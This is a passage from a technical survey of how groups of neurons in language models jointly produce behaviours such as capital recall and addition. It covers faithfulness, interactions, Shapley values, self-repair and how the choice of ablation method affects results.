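They tested the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group, which is in layer 23, more thoroughly by scaling it by multipliers from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In a majority of the questions, scaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The change presumably came at low multipliers, since the neuron normally promotes capitals. For this step, one neuron often had as much control over the answer as researchers usually seek from a group. In contrast, removing any one member of the "an" community has almost no effect.

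Arora and colleagues also measured how many neurons it takes to carry out a whole task, using subject–verb agreement in four simple sentence patterns. They defined the faithfulness of a group as

F = (m(group) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

where m is the average margin of the correct verb form over the wrong one when only the group, no neurons or all neurons keep their normal activations. The remaining neurons take their average activations. A group with an F of 1 preserves the full margin. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, came close to this, and ablating them instead removed nearly all of the margin.

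This is stronger than the communities' sufficiency because it covers the MLP neurons in every layer at once. But it applies to short templated sentences, such as "The parents are", while Shilov and colleagues tested their communities on ordinary text.

### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

A group can also perform one operation for several subjects. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the residual stream from such a question into an ordinary sum, the model often answered 14.

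To find the neurons responsible, the researchers first identified a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the result. Copying a prompt's values along these directions into another prompt makes the model give the first prompt's answer. They then measured how much of each layer 18 neuron's output vector lies in these directions, as a fraction of the vector's length. For addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. All the neurons that passed this threshold for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, except one for hours.

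| Task | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept in layer 18's MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The model still mostly worked when only these 28 neurons were left in the layer, but the other 14,308 could not make up for their loss. Removing the 28 ruined the model's arithmetic, so someone who had found the group using only questions about months might have wrongly labeled it a group for months.

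The activation of each of these neurons rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a period of 5 responds in the same way to 14, 19 and 24. The neurons with this period write to a plane that works like a dial with five positions, one for each remainder after dividing by 5. A single neuron can only move the result back and forth along its own output vector, so the model needs several neurons with different output vectors to reach every position. Their contributions add up to a vector pointing in the right direction.

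For 18 + 4, the dials for periods 5 and 20 should both point to 2, and the dial for period 2 should point to 0 because the answer is even. Together the dials narrow the answer down to 22.

One of these subgroups consists of two neurons that have a period of 2 and help to distinguish odd from even sums. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. If the correct sum is 14, for example, probability moves to 13 and 15.

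The 28 neurons are probably not the complete group. When the researchers kept only these neurons, most of the errors involved large numbers, which suggests that some neurons with long periods fell below the threshold. The result also depends on the question's wording. When the question was about the time of a flight, the intact model was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 23.0% without the 28 neurons and 20.3% when they were the only neurons kept in layer 18. For that wording, the rest of the layer was at least as useful as the group.

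Shilov and colleagues used this group to check their attribution score. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 14 of the 15 neurons for weekdays, but only 17 of the 28 for ordinary addition. Their own search found an addition community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. The counts of 28 and eight both depend on the method and its thresholds, so neither should be taken as the size of the model's addition mechanism.

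### Sorting a circuit's neurons automatically

Sorting neurons by hand is slow, and it lets researchers find the groups they expect. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the sorting for the same kind of question about state capitals. For each neuron and prompt, their method calculates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely answer.

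Two neurons are similar if they match in both respects. If u is the cosine similarity of their inputs and v that of their effects, with negative values set to 0, their similarity on a prompt is the harmonic mean

s = 2uv / (u + v).

When u is 0.9 and v is 0.1, s is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. This separates neurons that respond to the same text but promote different words, such as the "hospital" and "dosage" neurons in the earlier example. The method averages s over the prompts in which both neurons appear and then applies spectral clustering.

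It also solved a problem with Lange and colleagues' measures, which could put neurons with opposite effects in the same group. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs when the researchers applied k-means to the same information. But the clusters were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares each neuron's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

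The researchers then zeroed each cluster on the Dallas question. The labels come from language models.

| Cluster they zeroed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" 98.4% |

These results are easier to interpret than those for the six hand-picked groups, because zeroing doesn't reverse a group's contribution. Zeroing the first cluster made the model answer with the state instead of its capital, the same error that scaling the single "say a capital" neuron caused. If that neuron belongs to the cluster, it could account for much of the effect.

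Ablating most of the 64 clusters individually had little effect. Other clusters may compensate for the missing one, or the method may have split neurons that work together into separate clusters, since the researchers chose the number of clusters by hand. A smaller number would have produced larger clusters, and ablating those might have had larger but less specific effects.

ADAG includes neurons at every token position, unlike the community search. Arora and colleagues found that including every position matters most in the early layers. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

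*Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes two other ways to group the parts of a circuit. One gives a language model written descriptions of the parts, so it depends heavily on those descriptions being right. The other compares the parts' activations on prompts about chosen concepts, which avoids the descriptions but requires someone to choose the concepts.

Some neurons in a circuit may not fit any group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied an automatic method to 100 questions about state capitals and placed only 21.6% of the MLP neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. The paper suggests that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the circuits contained an average of 148 neurons but only 45 transcoder features. The method placed a similar number of each in groups, with averages of 32.1 neurons and 26.8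 features.

The groups that the method did not find are more informative than those it did. For a question about the state containing Burlington, it found a group of transcoder features for Vermont, the intermediate answer, but no group of neurons. The model may represent Vermont with neurons that also do other things, or with neurons that had too little influence to be included. ADAG would be less likely to reveal a missing group like this, because it assigns every neuron in the circuit to a cluster, whether or not it fits.

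## How the effects of a group's members add up

The neurons within a group may compensate for each other, like ADAG's clusters, or they may depend on each other. Removing the whole group doesn't show which is the case, so researchers also remove parts of the group and compare the results.

### Interactions, minimal subsets and Shapley values

Let Δ(S) be the effect of removing a set S of neurons, measured here by how far the margin falls:

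Δ(S) = margin of the intact model − margin without S.

If removing neuron i lowers the margin by 1, removing neuron j lowers it by 2 and removing both lowers it by 3, the effects are additive. The pairwise interaction measures any departure from this:

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j}).

The interaction is positive (synergy) if the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, and negative (redundancy) if it falls below that sum.

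These names can be confusing when neurons back each other up. In the earlier backup example, neurons A and B could each supply the same 3 points of margin, so only removing both had an effect, and I(A, B) = 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. By the definition above, this is synergy, although most people would call A and B redundant. The sign reverses if researchers start with both neurons removed and restore them, because either neuron restores all 3 points and the other then adds nothing. An interaction is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which network they started from.

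Other kinds of pair can have the same joint effect:

| How A and B are related | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(A and B) | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute independently | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| They perform two steps of one computation | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 |
| They back each other up | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

A minimal effective subset is a set of neurons whose removal has an effect above some threshold, while removing any smaller part of it does not. With a threshold of 2, the neurons that perform two steps have two such subsets, {A} and {B}, while each of the other two pairs has only {A, B}. Lowering the threshold to 1 would also give the independent neurons two minimal subsets, so the number of subsets depends on both the threshold and the neurons.

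The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint effect among the members. One removes the neurons one at a time in every possible order, and averages the effect of each neuron's removal. In the backup pair, removing A has no effect if A goes first and an effect of 3 if A goes second, so its value is 1.5. For a group of n neurons, the value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|),

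where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) shows that this formula gives no credit to a neuron that contributes nothing to any subset, and equal credit to two neurons that contribute the same to every subset. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), which ranks neurons by these values, also requires them to add up to the total. Unlike the interaction, the Shapley value is the same whether one removes neurons from the intact model or restores them to the ablated one. But every neuron in the table has a Shapley value of 1.5, so the value can't distinguish backups from independent neurons or from steps of one computation.

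Computing an exact Shapley value requires measuring the effect of ablating every subset of the group, and each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets. A group of six neurons has 64 subsets, and a group of 30 has more than a billion.

### Subsets of the "an" community

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six-neuron community that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". They used 100 prompts on which the community had passed their necessity and sufficiency tests. Before removing any members, they zeroed every other MLP neuron in the six layers, except the four always-on neurons, so that the zeroed neurons couldn't compensate for a missing member. They then measured the average KL divergence from the intact model. Each member is in a different layer, so its layer identifies it in this table.

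| Members they kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

How much the layer 14 neuron matters depends on which other members are present. Removing it from the full community raises the divergence by 0.01 at most. But when all six members have been removed, restoring this neuron alone lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is 86% of the improvement from restoring all six.

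Shilov and colleagues call the pattern "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions to the same behaviour. The contributions do not have to come from particular partners. The divergence is below 0.5 in four of the five pairs that include the layer 14 neuron.

Other communities can pass a test of group necessity because of a single member. One that passes easily has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 and helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from a file called Delta.exe. Removing just one of these neurons, in layer 23, raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the intact model were certain of a token, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to about 0.0006.

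### All subsets of twelve neurons

A small study, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), found a more even pattern. It follows up a demonstration in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons related to *The Lion King* from a 32-billion-parameter model changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires, using different neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

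Each question requires two facts. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz looked for neurons whose activations could make the model give the intermediate answer (here, Simba) instead of the final one. Yavuz used patching rather than ablation, running the model on a question about only the first fact, such as who the main character is, and copying neurons' activations from its last token to the last token of the full question.

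The margin was the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", or the equivalent for other questions. Yavuz used the gradient to estimate each neuron's separate effect on the margin, then measured the effect directly for the 300 neurons with the highest estimates. Each final group had the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group.

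| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions on which the full group made the margin negative | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Joint effect relative to the sum of separate effects (slope) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that made the margin negative | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
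| Questions with disjoint subsets that each did so | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Patching 12 random neurons from the same layers never made the margin negative. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subsets had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect generally grew smoothly with the number of neurons.

The slopes mean that a subset's effect was typically about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects. Many small interactions could produce this shortfall, even though few pairs were counted as interacting. Suppose the separate effects of 12 neurons add up to 10 logits and their joint effect is 8. The missing 2 logits average about 0.03 for each of the group's 66 pairs. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it was at least three times the numerical error, which was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits depending on the model. In the worst case, interactions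 of almost 1.5 logits could therefore go uncounted.

The way Yavuz chose the neurons also makes additive effects more likely. All 12 had to look influential on their own, so the method would tend to exclude neurons that matter only when others are ablated. Yavuz acknowledges this limitation.

Disjoint subsets (subsets that share no neuron) were more common when the model was less confident. Among questions on which ablating the full group made the margin negative, they existed for 13 of the 15 with an initial margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the exact comparison is weak evidence, but additive effects would produce the same tendency. If ablating each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5, ablating five is enough to make a margin of 2 negative, and the group contains two separate sets of five. A margin of 4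 requires ablating nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. Finding two disjoint subsets that are each sufficient therefore doesn't show that the model has two separate mechanisms.

The groups were fairly specific to their questions. The subsets ranked almost the same by their effect on a question as by their effect on rephrased versions of it, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. When Yavuz patched the same neurons in a different two-fact question, using activations from that question's own first step, the margin fell by 9% to 18% of its initial value, compared with 152% to 189% on the original question.

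Copying activations from an unrelated two-fact question also lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, though with wide uncertainty, so these results don't show that the neurons carry only the intermediate answer. Much of the effect may come from disrupting the correct answer, with the activations for "Simba" also shifting the output in a particular direction.

### How the measure can create an interaction

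The effects of neurons in the "an" community seem to interact strongly, while those in Yavuz's groups seem nearly additive. Part of the difference may be that the first was measured with KL divergence and the second with the margin. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, prefers the correct one by a margin of 6, and has three neurons that each contribute 2.5 to that margin.

| Neurons removed | Margin | Probability of the correct answer | KL divergence |
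|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.68 |

Every removal lowers the margin by exactly 2.5, so the neurons' effects on the logits add up without interaction. But removing two neurons together produces a KL divergence of 0.30, while their separate effects add up to only 0.04. Removing a third adds another 1.38. The divergence changes little while the correct answer is well ahead, but once it falls behind, each further logit of lost margin adds almost 1 to the divergence.

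This could account for much of what happened in the "an" community. If the intact model is certain of one token and there is only one alternative, a divergence of d corresponds to a margin of −log(eᵈ − 1). The members' contributions can be estimated from this formula after subtracting the divergence of 0.06 that remains when all six are present. The margin would be about −4.5 with no members, 0.15 with only the layer 14 neuron, and 4.6 with the neurons in layers 5 and 14, which gives contributions of about 4.6 for layer 14 and 4.4 for layer 5. The difference between removing two members and removing three gives about 2.2 for layer 12.

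If these contributions added up, keeping only the neurons in layers 5 and 12 would give a divergence of 0.17, and removing only the one in layer 14 would give 0.07. Shilov and colleagues measured about 0.2 and at most 0.07, respectively. So each neuron could be contributing a fixed amount, with the total being more than the model needs on these prompts. In that case, no neuron would have to change what it does when another is removed.

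The agreement doesn't prove that the effects are additive. The calculation treats averages over 100 prompts as if they came from a single choice between two tokens, and a tiny error in a small divergence greatly changes the estimated margin. Measuring the margin directly for the same 64 subsets would be a much better test.

The choice of measure can't explain why Yavuz's slopes are below 1, because the slopes are already measured in logits. It also doesn't explain why one neuron matters so much in the copying community. That neuron might make a very large contribution itself, or the other members might depend on it, and a divergence of 7.37 is compatible with either. The two studies used different models, behaviours and interventions, so we can't tell from them whether the groups combine their effects differently.

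### Facts that either of two sets can support

The effects of neurons that back each other up aren't additive, even when measured by the margin. Degenerate knowledge neurons are supposed to be an example.

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* gives an example with ten neurons associated with one fact. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 doesn't significantly lower the probability of the answer, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five does. Each set may also take part in other facts, so the two need not be copies of each other. Removing one set might leave the fact under study intact but damage something else.

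Testing every subset would take too long, so the paper tested only pairs. It suppressed each knowledge neuron separately, kept those with no significant effect, and then suppressed every pair of the remaining neurons to find pairs that did have one. It found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in two multilingual models, so they aren't just a result of a model learning the same fact in several languages. But it tested only neurons with high attribution scores, which a perfect backup might not have.

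In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) objected that a fact may need more than two neurons. They grouped knowledge neurons by the strength of their connections and looked for several groups that could each support the same fact. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. When they tested the earlier pairs in the same way, suppressing both neurons lowered the probability by only 0.9%, which casts doubt on how well the search for pairs works.

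The larger drop after suppressing every group doesn't establish that the groups back each other up, because it is measured in probabilities and additive contributions could produce it too. In the example with a margin of 6, the three neurons don't back each other up, yet removing one or two of them lowers the probability by 15% on average and removing all three lowers it by 82%. Chen and colleagues also report that the probability usually stays high until the last group is gone, which is stronger evidence of backup. Repeating the test with margins would show whether the earlier removals had no effect or one that the probability concealed.

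### Compensation by later layers

Components outside the group can also compensate for an ablated neuron. In a transformer, later layers receive the altered residual stream and may change their outputs in a way that partly restores the original prediction. Researchers call this self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers respond to an ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured two effects on the logit of the model's original top token. The direct effect is the change that would follow if every other layer's output stayed the same. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one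 would expect it to be larger if later layers relied on the replaced output.

When the researchers ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the top token's logit, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that directly added 2 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.6.

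This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only reason networks develop this compensation. McGrath and colleagues tentatively suggest that training may occasionally damage parts of a network, which would favor robustness. They ablated whole layers, so their results don't show whether removing a small group of neurons triggers the same compensation.

Some of the compensation for an ablation comes from normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its logits, so if an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling makes everything that remains in it larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of this compensation, called self-repair, to normalisation and part to MLP neurons in late layers that counteract an earlier component and do so less when it is ablated.

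Self-repair is one reason why removing components separately can badly underestimate the effect of removing them together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small that involves attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) instead of neurons. After a text in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". Three heads copy the right name to the output, but removing all three lowers the margin between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

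To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For a removed set S and a candidate u, the change in effect is

Δ(S ∪ {u}) − Δ(S) − Δ({u}).

This quantity has the same form as a pairwise interaction, with a set in place of one neuron. Gong and colleagues prove that it equals the sum of all interactions between u and members of S, including those that involve three or more units. Researchers can therefore detect a backup for a group without testing every subset of it.

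The ranking placed one of the eight known backups above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best ranking based only on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does. The same procedure should work for neurons, but it needs a starting set to remove. If two neurons backed each other up perfectly, removing either one alone would have no effect, so a researcher would have no reason to start with either.

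Researchers disagree about whether backups switch on when a component is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the backups were already counteracting the component before its removal. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the two answers.

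Instead of only removing these core neurons' signal, they varied it gradually. They described its strength with a number λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron gives no information about whether the statement is true, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. Between −1 and 1, a later neuron's contribution to the correct answer roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = b + γλ,

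where b and γ are constants for that neuron. If b is 0 and γ is −2, the neuron lowers the margin by 2 in the intact model, has no effect when the core signal is missing, and raises the margin by 2 when the signal is reversed. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead contribute nothing at first and then suddenly start to help.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, which included parts of attention heads as well as neurons. Of these, 52 were counterweights like this one, 16 had contributions that rose and fell with the core signal, and 13 had no reliable slope. Counterweights may be less common in general, because the researchers chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tested only one task. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

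Suppose a main neuron adds 5 to the margin and a counterweight neuron responds by subtracting 2. Removing the main neuron lowers the margin by 3, because the counterweight stops subtracting. Removing only the counterweight raises the margin by 2. The separate effects add up to a decrease of 1, but removing both neurons lowers the margin by 3, so the interaction is 2. A main neuron and its backup also have a positive interaction, but removing only the dormant backup has no effect, while removing only a counterweight raises the margin. Single-neuron ablation can therefore help explain a positive interaction, even though it would not have predicted one.

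Ahmad and colleagues also studied the circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights. This is hard to reconcile fully with the results of Gong and colleagues, who identified backups by looking for heads whose effects grew after the main heads were removed. A counterweight that merely opposed the answer less would have a smaller effect than before. Some heads may oppose the answer in the intact model and support it once the main signal is weak enough.

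There is also evidence that opposition between components is normal in language models. Without ablating anything, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between their outputs averaged about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this correction can't explain self-repair there.

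Compensation can also make core neurons look less important individually than they are together. In models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that slightly weakening both signals changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each signal alone. They attribute the excess to the other core neuron, which still carries the signal when only one is weakened.

### Features and attention heads

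Studies of other kinds of unit have found different patterns. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated sparse autoencoder features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. Removing two features from the same biological pathway had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had about 59%. Of 5,000 effects on later features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and only seven were larger.

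Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, which matches the term's use for joint effects smaller than the sum of the individual effects. But if the features were perfect backups for one another, their joint effects would have been larger than the sum. The features could instead be successive steps of the same computation, or there could be a limit on how far the later features can change. The study covered only eight sets of three features, so it provides little evidence about how features combine in general, and even less about neurons in language models.

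In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) use "synergy" in a different sense, to mean information that two attention heads carry jointly and neither carries alone. They calculated it from the heads' activity while language models wrote 100-token responses, and found that it was highest in the middle layers. Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than ablating heads in random order. This suggests that such heads are important, but the comparison doesn't test whether removing two of them together does more damage than the total damage from removing each one separately.

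## What the removed activations are replaced with

To remove a neuron, researchers have to overwrite its activation with some other value, and that value can decide whether a group seems to matter at all. In one experiment by Yavuz, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin of the correct answer by 27%, but setting them to their average activations had almost no effect. Researchers have six main options:

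| Method | What they write in | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the neurons write nothing? | Almost none |
| Mean ablation | The average activation over a reference dataset | Does the prediction depend on how the activations vary within that dataset? | Choosing the dataset and collecting averages |
| Resampling | The activation on another input | Would values from another input do just as well? | Extra runs, repeated for several inputs |
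| Patching | The activation on a chosen source input | Do the neurons carry the difference between the two inputs? | Designing matched pairs of inputs |
| Peak ablation | The most common activation | What happens if the neurons stay at their resting level? | Recording every neuron's distribution |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | How well could the model do without information from the neurons? | Training new constants for every group |

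An MLP neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the residual stream. But some neurons are never close to zero in normal use, so setting them to zero may give later layers a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, favour mean ablation and resampling, which keep activations closer to their usual values. These methods remove only the information that varies across the inputs used to obtain the replacement values.

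Choosing those inputs can be difficult. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) used a large set of arithmetic problems, separate from its test problems, and calculated an average for each token position, which works when every prompt has the same layout. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tried mean ablation on competition mathematics, where prompts vary widely. Replacing either of two sets of five attention heads with averages lowered the model's score from about 60 to about 50, so the method barely distinguished between the sets. The paper therefore used zero ablation, and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely switched off.

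Patching needs pairs of inputs that differ in one relevant respect, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". It isn't strictly ablation, because the input that supplies the replacement activations depends on the current input. In this example, later layers could still get the first number, 86, from the patched activations.

### Why the choice matters more for groups

A neuron's activation on an input x can be split into its average and its deviation from that average:

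aᵢ(x) = μᵢ + δᵢ(x).

Zero ablation removes both a neuron's average activation and the current deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a neuron averages 2.5 and its current activation is 2.6, zero ablation changes it by 2.6 and mean ablation changes it by 0.1.

For a group of neurons in one layer, the contributions to the residual stream add up to M + D(x), where

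M = Σ μᵢvᵢ and D(x) = Σ δᵢ(x)vᵢ.

M is the same for every input, so zeroing the group shifts the stream by a constant amount, −M, in addition to removing D(x).

The length of M grows in proportion to the size of the group when the neurons' average contributions, μᵢvᵢ, point the same way, and with the square root of the group's size when they point in random directions. Suppose each contribution has a length of 0.1. If 100 of them point the same way, M has a length of 10. If they point in random directions, the squared length of M is the sum of the 100 squared lengths plus terms for each pair of neurons, which average out to zero. The squared length is then about 100 × 0.01 = 1, so M has a length of about 1.

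Researchers rarely choose groups at random. Ranking neurons by activation times gradient selects ones that all support the answer, so their effects on the margin have the same sign even if their output vectors otherwise differ. The constant part of the group's effect then grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. In a random group, the neurons' effects have mixed signs and largely cancel. A selected group can therefore have a much larger effect than a random one purely because of the constant part.

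The total deviation, D(x), may grow more slowly with group size than the total average, M. Suppose that 100 neurons have perfectly aligned output vectors, and that each one's deviation typically contributes 0.1, the same as its average. If the deviations are independent, they partly cancel on any given input, so D(x) has a typical length of only about 1, compared with 10 for M. Zeroing then changes the stream about 1.4 times as much as mean ablation does for one neuron, and about ten times as much for all 100. If the neurons rise and fall together, as they might if they track the same concept, D(x) also grows in proportion to the size of the group.

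The methods can be compared by the average squared length of the change they make to the stream. Let V be the average squared length of D(x):

| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Averages | V |
| Values from an unrelated input | 2V |
| Zeros | V + \|M\|² |

Resampling makes a larger change than mean ablation because it removes one input's deviations from the mean and adds another's. The figure of 2V applies when both inputs come from the same dataset and one input supplies the values for the whole group. Taking each neuron's value from a different input could produce a combination of values that never otherwise occurs.

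The averages change the stream less than any other constants would, but they don't necessarily do the least damage. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in ten and 0 on the others. Its average is 0.5, a value it never takes. If 100 such neurons respond to different topics, mean ablation makes all of them slightly active at once, which might disrupt later layers more than setting them all to 0 would.

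### A group that carried a constant signal

Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The model had to answer with a letter, so the margin was between the two letters. Yavuz had chosen the group's 12 neurons, which came from two layers, for their effects when zeroed.

| Intervention | Median fall in the margin |
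|---|---|
| Zeroing the 12 neurons | 27% |
| Zeroing 12 random neurons | 0% |
| Using averages from other capital questions | 0% |
| Using values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Using values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |

The group passed several other tests. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted the effect of every subset almost perfectly, and no pair had a clear interaction. Rephrasing the questions barely changed the ranking of the subsets, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. On ten new questions about capitals, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%. Without the last three rows of the table, one might have concluded that these neurons store or retrieve the capitals.

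But the neurons' activations hardly varied. An activation typically differed by only 0.12 from that neuron's average on the other questions, while the typical size of an activation was 2.53. Zeroing therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, and Yavuz found no evidence that it removed information about Paris or any other city. The successful transfer to new questions fits this explanation, since a constant signal is present in all of them. Additivity is also consistent with it, because constant contributions can add up just as informative ones can.

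The signal's purpose is unclear. One neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. A constant push towards "A" would hurt when B is correct, so these neurons probably don't favour a letter directly. They may instead affect how strongly later layers express the answer the model has found, for example by indicating that the prompt calls for an option letter.

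If so, the neurons carry information about the format of the question. Their activations might be very different in a recipe or a news report, and replacing them with values from such texts could do as much damage as zeroing. The experiment is stronger evidence that the neurons don't help distinguish between these capitals than that they carry no information at all. It also covered few questions and one small model. In Yavuz's later test on two-fact questions, replacing the activations of neurons selected by zeroing did similar damage whether the replacements were zeros or values from other questions.

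A more extreme case involves coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few coordinates in LLaMA2-7B have enormous, almost constant values at certain tokens, such as the first. One averages about 2,557, while a typical coordinate is around 0.2. Setting these few values to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. The two neurons whose removal ruined arithmetic in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment were also active mainly on the first token, so they may help produce such values.

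Zeroing large constant values isn't always harmful, so their size is a poor guide to how much a model depends on them. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wide range of models. Zeroing the values raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to about 18,400 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma 3 12B. Setting the values to their averages made almost no difference in either model.

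### Peak ablation

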